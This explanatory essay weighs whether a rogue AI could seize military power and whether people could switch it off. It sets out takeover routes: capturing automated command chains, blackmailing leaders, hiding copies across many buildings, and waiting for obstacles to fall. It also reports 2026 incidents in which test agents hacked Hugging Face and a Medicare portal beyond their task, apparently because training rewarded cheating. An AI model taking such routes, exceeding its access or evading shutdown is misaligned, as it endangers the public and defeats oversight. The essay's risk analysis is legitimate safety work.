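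Cotra is worried here about a company abusing its power, but a rogue AI that had gained control of the company would have the same two options. The secret weapon is the harder option. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy points out that nuclear fission has been in textbooks for almost a hundred years, but only nine countries have ever built the bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get. The double agent needs neither, since it works with weapons other people have made.

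An army of people is hard to turn in this way. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how officers break orders into smaller ones as they pass them down. Each officer can question or delay an order, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so one corrupt commander or hacked message cannot turn the whole force. A machine that carries out every valid order removes this protection. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" designs, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. An AI could later direct the drones, and another AI could direct that one.

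The danger grows well before AI has replaced everyone in the chain of command. If 1,000 officers control equal shares of a force, an attacker has to win over 500 of them to get half of it, but if four AI systems control it equally, the attacker needs only two. Torges expects militaries to gradually adopt this arrangement because it gives them more capability for less money, and once one country automates, its rivals may feel they have to follow.

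### Steckler's reply

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who is now a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks these stories cover the physical world too briefly. An AI that wanted to seize power would still need to be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He says it could take over existing arsenals, build its own, persuade armed forces not to fight back, or combine these routes.

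On the first route, Steckler starts with how much the AI would have to capture. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is guarded, crewed by humans and not connected to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

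The military would therefore have to replace much of this equipment with machines that an AI could control, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Even a new Army fitness test took twelve years, as Steckler reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds.

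This is strong evidence about peacetime, but armies can change faster when they have to. A firm with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small piloted drones as too low-tech, then adopted them to avoid losing more territory. Old equipment can also stay in service long after it has stopped deciding battles. The army that still had horses in the 1940s fought mainly with tanks, trucks and aircraft. An AI would need to control only enough of a military's equipment to beat or deter the rest.

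The second route, building a new arsenal, requires an industry. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. The United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earths, and one manufacturer told reporters that building drones without Chinese components costs a hundred times as much. A rogue AI with an excellent drone design would still have to buy parts for thousands of drones a day, and such large orders would be hard to hide.

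Having many tanks and bases offers much less protection on the third route. An AI might threaten, blackmail or persuade leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and two million troops could obey that order as readily as any other. Or it might gain control of something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that fighting back seemed too risky. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. Officers would probably question an order to surrender to a machine, and some would refuse it. But an AI that wanted them to stay in barracks for a day might be able to give them an ordinary reason.

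### What armed forces had automated by late 2026

How soon any of this could happen depends on where armed forces use AI. Weapons mostly contain narrow software that does one task, such as following a target. Planning staffs and commanders increasingly use general-purpose models, the kind that might have aims of their own.

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles on its own once an operator switches it to automatic, and radar-hunting missiles that find their target after launch without further human control. Newer drones in Ukraine extend these ideas at low cost. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a drone can continue towards a target the pilot has already selected. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites a 2025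 finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones an army needs for each one that arrives falls from nearly seven to between one and two.

Each of these drones still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. A small drone cannot carry the computing hardware for a large model, and the best object-detection software that runs on portable hardware performs about 30% worse than the laboratory version. Many pilots now steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. A rogue AI that broke into such a drone's software would still need someone to switch the drone on, launch it and steer it.

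General-purpose models have spread much faster in headquarters. In the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, US commanders used Anthropic's Claude inside Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that it helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's older image-recognition software marks possible targets on satellite or drone video with a yellow box, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A person can then compare the available aircraft or missiles and order the strike without leaving the program.

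An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. That rate averages one target every 17 seconds, and 50 officers each spending twelve hours a day on checks would have about seven minutes per target. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI could find targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

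US forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so finding targets was no longer their main constraint. Steckler judges that the strikes did not bring strategic success, and Arquilla (2026) goes further in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calling the AI-aided air campaign a failure. A large lead in one part of warfare did not give the United States a decisive advantage over a much weaker country.

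The US military also uses AI as ordinary office software. By August 2026, 1.7 million people, more than 42% of the defence workforce, were using its platform for AI models and had created 100,000 AI agents on it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). In June the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the system does "not autonomously select or strike targets". A January strategy requires the military to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to test them.

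*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base that shows why commanders want such tools. An AI system drew up plans in less than a minute, and assessors judged 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners would still have to finish. Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but not the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They warn that a staff with too few people may not cope if a network fails in battle.

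The division between narrow software in weapons and general models in offices is becoming less clear. *Automating the Kill Chain* describes a demonstration by Scout AI in which a commander gave an order in plain language and AI agents directed ground and air robots to find and destroy a vehicle. The Pentagon has offered $100 million in prizes for drone swarms that obey spoken commands, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. OpenAI says it keeps its models in the cloud and off weapons hardware. This limit may become harder to keep, because a drone that cannot reach the cloud can only use AI it carries on board, and Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none.

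Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that competition could eventually push people out of battle decisions altogether, though he expects this to take decades. That supports Steckler on timing. But Steckler's figures on guarded and crewed equipment are little help in assessing headquarters, where AI is spreading fastest. The human crew of a tank with no internet connection still follows orders, and an AI that writes the intelligence summary can influence those orders.

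Something like this may already have happened by accident. In September 2026 CNN reported that a military AI had produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the incident as a near miss between two nuclear powers. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can cause misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. The incident shows that having a person make the final decision is a weak safeguard when that person's information comes from the AI, though it does not show that an AI could deceive commanders on purpose, repeatedly and without discovery.

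### Whether the obstacles multiply

Steckler grants that a very capable AI might overcome any one obstacle. His main argument is that a takeover requires it to overcome all of them, and that the "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst scenarios improbable. Suppose a takeover has to get past five obstacles, and the AI has an even chance with each, whatever happens with the others. Its chance of getting past all five is

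(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

If an AI had an 80% chance of overcoming each of five obstacles, its chance of overcoming all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. A long list of obstacles is therefore reassuring only if most of them are hard.

The calculation also assumes that the obstacles are independent, but Steckler's own research suggests they may not be. In his Carnegie paper, he sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds, including culture, bureaucracy, politics and testing, and concludes that a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of them together. If one event removed three of the five obstacles, the AI's chance would rise from 3.1% to 25%. If such an event had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the AI's overall chance would be 0.9 × 3.1% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 5%, and nearly half of that would come from the unlikely event. A sudden jump in AI ability could have a similar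 effect, because a more capable model would be better at hacking and persuasion, and generals would be keener to use it.

An AI would also need only one of the three routes to work. If each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one working would be about 9%. The real chance would be lower, because early discovery of the AI's plans would probably block all three.

Waiting makes the largest difference. Suppose each of the five remaining obstacles has an even chance of disappearing every year and does not come back. The chance that all of them are gone is 3% after one year but 85% after five years. The AI might not have to do much during those years, since armed forces are themselves working to remove several of the obstacles.

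| Assumption about the five obstacles | Chance of getting past all of them |
|---|---|
| Independent, one attempt | 3% |
| One event removes three of them | 25% |
| The AI waits up to five years and keeps every gain | 85% |
| The same, with an even chance of discovery after each unsuccessful year | 24% |

The last row allows for Steckler's point that delay also gives people time to become more alert to the risks. An AI might also lose some of its gains. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most secret networks to eight. That made it much less dependent on any single model.

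It also matters whether the AI waits before or after it attacks. *Will there be an AI hegemon* argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon did well while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once they slowed down and coalitions formed against them. An AI that still seemed loyal would give nobody a reason to form a coalition, so waiting would do it little harm. After it attacked, each week of delay would give its opponents more time to coordinate.

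All these probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they illustrate where Steckler's argument is strong. He gives good reasons to doubt any particular story of a military takeover within the next few years, when most weapons will still need crews. His argument is weaker for later decades because it depends on armed forces staying much as they are now.

### How much of the contrast with films survives

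The closest thing to a film robot in 2026 was probably the Phantom, a humanlike machine made by the San Francisco company Foundation. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes footage from May of the Phantom gingerly loading a mortar. A rogue AI would lose if it had to fight today's armies with such machines.

Cotra's scenario is a more serious challenge to the contrast, because weapons matter in it. If a rogue AI controlled no force and could not deter anyone else's, soldiers could eventually walk into the buildings where it ran, so the films are right about the need for force. But in her scenario the AI becomes so useful through research that people trust it with weapons. People make the important decisions years before any fighting, when they choose which systems to buy, how long to test them and who has to confirm an order. By the time open conflict began, the AI might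 control so much of the force that a threat would be enough.

This also means that people can act early. Cotra proposes that AI companies should have to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody else falls far behind, and should train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would help people defend themselves against a rogue AI that was ahead of all others, but it could also spread a misaligned model to every customer. The second relies on training, which by definition has failed if an AI is rogue.

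Torges's proposals, which he adapts from how states protect nuclear weapons, do not require the AI to be trustworthy. Armed forces could authenticate every order cryptographically, limit how much of the force any one system can reach, and require several parties to approve a large operation. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two measures, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which restricts it. Cryptographic checks would do little against an AI that had broken the code or already held a post with authority to give orders. Limiting each system's reach would still help, unless the systems failed or rebelled together. Using eight suppliers is safer than using one, but much less than eight times as safe if all their models learned in similar ways.

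## Electricity, chips and the off switch: whether people could stop it

An AI in command of weapons would still be a program running on computers, and people own the buildings, supply the electricity and replace the broken parts. Whether people could stop it by switching it off depends on how long it would need their work and how quickly they would act once something went wrong.

### What one data centre needs

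The 2025 design for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, 1.2 gigawatts of power and room for about 400,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The campus would use roughly as much electricity as a million American homes, or three kilowatts per chip, counting cooling and networking. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which pumped liquid carries away. If the pumps stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Gas turbines on the site can supply about 360 megawatts, less than a third of the full demand, and the gas comes through a pipeline that other people run.

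Chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, puts their lifetime at about five to seven years. At that rate, the Abilene site, with 400,000 chips, would need about 160 to 220 new ones a day. Faults also interrupt the work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults stopped the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the Abilene site would have a fault every seven or eight minutes. Software handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions, but it can only work around a broken chip until a person replaces it.

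The site depends on many more people than its own technicians. Others run the power plants, make spare parts for the grid and manufacture the chips. The chip supply chain crosses many countries and has only a few companies at each stage. Much of what those companies know is unwritten. AI Impacts points out that engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

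### Why killing everyone early could be suicide

Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which everyone on Earth dies at once. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died tomorrow, the power plants would soon stop, and the AI would lose power and stop too.

A clever AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. But it would have to practise them before it could be confident of success, and AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its intentions. It could instead persuade or force the right workers to carry on, but it would need almost all of them, and there are a great many in many countries. The argument assumes that the AI cares about the future. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

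One commenter complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to make it smaller, such as storing spare chips. Suppose an AI held the Abilene site and ran only 40,000 chips at a time, keeping the other 360,000 in reserve. The site would need only 120 megawatts, which a large solar farm with batteries could provide. If stored chips did not deteriorate, the supply would last 50 to 70 years. The AI would still need robots to swap the chips and maintain the panels, but perhaps thousands instead of millions. It could then rebuild industry slowly. This would be a gamble, because running out of a single part it could not make might end the project, but AI Impacts' argument does not rule it out.

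An AI's need for human workers would also protect people's lives better than their freedom, because the AI could take power and keep the workers alive. The Spaniards in Peru depended on local labour for decades and still ruled.

### How long an AI would need human labour

The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* accepts that an AI would need its own workforce before it could do without people, but argues that ordinary robots would be enough. In its scenario, the AI first gains power in one country by ruling through human figureheads. Robots then build more robots, some of them humanlike so they can operate machines designed for people. The essay's rough guess is that this would take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres, and other countries could see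 the construction and attack.

A year looks very short, because experienced companies take several years to build a leading chip factory and get it working well, and the essay's robots would first have to build themselves.

Robots in 2026 were far from ready for such work. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanlike robots in 2025. A robot made by the American company Figure spent months of that year at a BMW factory in South Carolina doing a single useful task, loading metal parts for welding. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Even laboratory robots still needed people to fix them.

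Estimating roughly how long the dependence might last requires assumptions about how many robots an AI would need and how fast production grows. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so ten million robots would be one for every 360 workers, and 100 million would be one for every 36. The table starts from 13,000 robots in 2025 and shows when the total built would reach each number if none wore out.

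| Yearly growth in production | 10 million robots | 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2034 | 2037 |
| Triples | 2031 | 2033 |
| Grows tenfold | 2028 | 2029 |

Tenfold growth for several years running would probably require something like a wartime conversion of the car industry. With doubling or tripling, the dependence would last until between 2031 and 2037. The estimate assumes that by then each robot can do a trained worker's job, which no robot on sale in 2026 could, and that robots can learn the unwritten knowledge in chip factories. If either takes longer, the dependence would last longer. A superintelligence might shorten it by designing better robots, and an AI willing to risk relying on stored chips could act with far fewer robots.

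It could also just wait, since people are building the robots anyway, for their own reasons.

### Why people might not pull the plug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked an AI safety researcher whether they could unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, the researcher answers that a system becomes hard to switch off if it gains power very fast or without anyone noticing, has backups, can defend itself, makes copies of itself, or if people depend on it. The researcher calls this "un-unpluggability" and argues that enough of any one of these properties could produce it.

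Its author expects dependence on AI to cause trouble first. Large banks are "too big to fail" because their collapse would hurt so many people, and an AI that ran hospitals' records or a country's deliveries would be hard to shut down for the same reason. People who had come to see an AI as a friend or partner could also resist. Everyone who benefits from the system has a reason to oppose switching it off, so it is unclear who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" would be. One commenter thought shutting such systems down could become unthinkable even if everybody agreed that they carried a 1% risk of human extinction.

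Companies routinely build in backups so that their services keep running if somebody cuts the power to some of the machines, and a rogue AI might inherit this protection. It could add to it by copying itself elsewhere, but each copy of a large model needs suitable chips, which use a lot of electricity. However, if an AI spread 100,000 chips over a thousand buildings, with 100 in each, and each chip used three kilowatts, each building would draw 300 kilowatts, about as much as 250 homes. That would be easy to miss among ordinary business customers.

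The scattered chips would come to only a quarter of the Abilene site, though, and they would be poorly suited to training a large new model, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Cutting off electricity is therefore a good way to stop an AI that needs huge sites to improve itself. It works less well against an AI that has already spread, because people would have to find every copy. Cutting the power works whatever the AI wants, provided that people can still do it by hand. If an AI also ran the grid, it might control the switch.

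*Can't we just unplug it?* suggests faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres, but only as a minor help. It also considers licensing and monitoring computing power, but says this would probably come too late once a self-copying AI was loose.

### How long people took to notice in 2026

An off switch is useful only if people notice the problem, agree to act and act in time. Two incidents in 2026 provide dates for these stages, though the AI was not trying to take over anything in either case.

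In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Citing OpenAI's technical account, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into accounts at two other services and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (CNA, 2026), outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been taking over Hugging Face user accounts since May.

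An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call looked into the alert, judged that it was not serious enough to act on, and let the test continue. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation which found that the agent behind the July break-in had been loose for a week before the company noticed. By then, the threat had long been contained and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI later paused some of its work and delayed a model, and the attorney general of Alabama opened an investigation.

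The Australian case was less serious but took much longer. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

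| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |

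OpenAI found the incident only when it searched through billions of past test and training runs, and then took another month to tell anyone in Australia. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than a person would do 25 years of human thinking in those 92 days.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denies that the Hugging Face agent had gone rogue. He said it cheated to complete its task: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." OpenAI likewise attributes the behaviour to agents trying to complete security tests, and found that training had sometimes rewarded them for such methods. The incidents are therefore a much better guide to how slowly organisations react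 than to what an AI would want.

These cases also do not show how a more capable AI would fare. The agents were not trying to stay hidden for months, and their models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could end the tests at any time. An AI that hid its activity would probably take longer to find, and there may be other cases that nobody has discovered. But companies now know what to look for, and Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

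### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the Hugging Face agents had acted as a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the group. He said a more capable swarm with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

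He gives no calculation for the date, and "the entire internet" is a very large target. Mirai, one of the best-known botnets, hijacked about 600,000 devices in 2016, out of billions online. Most hijacked devices would also be useless for running a large model, since a device like a security camera has far too little memory. A botnet could still do enormous harm by disrupting services, but it would not give an AI billions of new machines to run on.

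AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) notes that critics had dismissed earlier warnings as attempts to hype AI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. That is a good reason to examine the claim closely, but it doesn't explain why Amodei would ask for limits on his own company. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the proposed limits are far too weak. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop.

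Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call to slow down, but President Trump rejected it, according to Népszava's *Átveheti az internet feletti hatalmat az AI akár 6-12 hónapon belül* (2026). The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

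### A waiting period for new models

If institutions cannot speed up enough, the alternative is to slow the research. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AIs can be used to improve AIs (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company could not use it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

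Waiting to use each new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the wait lasts *w* days and research with the old model runs at a fraction *q* of the speed possible with the new one, the delay is *w*(1 − *q*) days per generation. With a 60-day wait and *q* at two thirds, the delay is 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations.

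More detailed modeling gives similar answers. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. These delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who compares the slowdown to a driver reducing speed, revised the driver's new speed from 50 km/h to 85.

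Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland answers that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so some agreement with China will likely be needed anyway.

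The wait might be more useful for finding problems than as a delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done in Australia, so a 60-day wait would have been just long enough and a 14-day wait much too short. Both would have ended before the Australians heard about it. The proposal also restricts only what companies do with a new model, so an AI already running on stolen or rented computers could continue its own research while everyone else waited.
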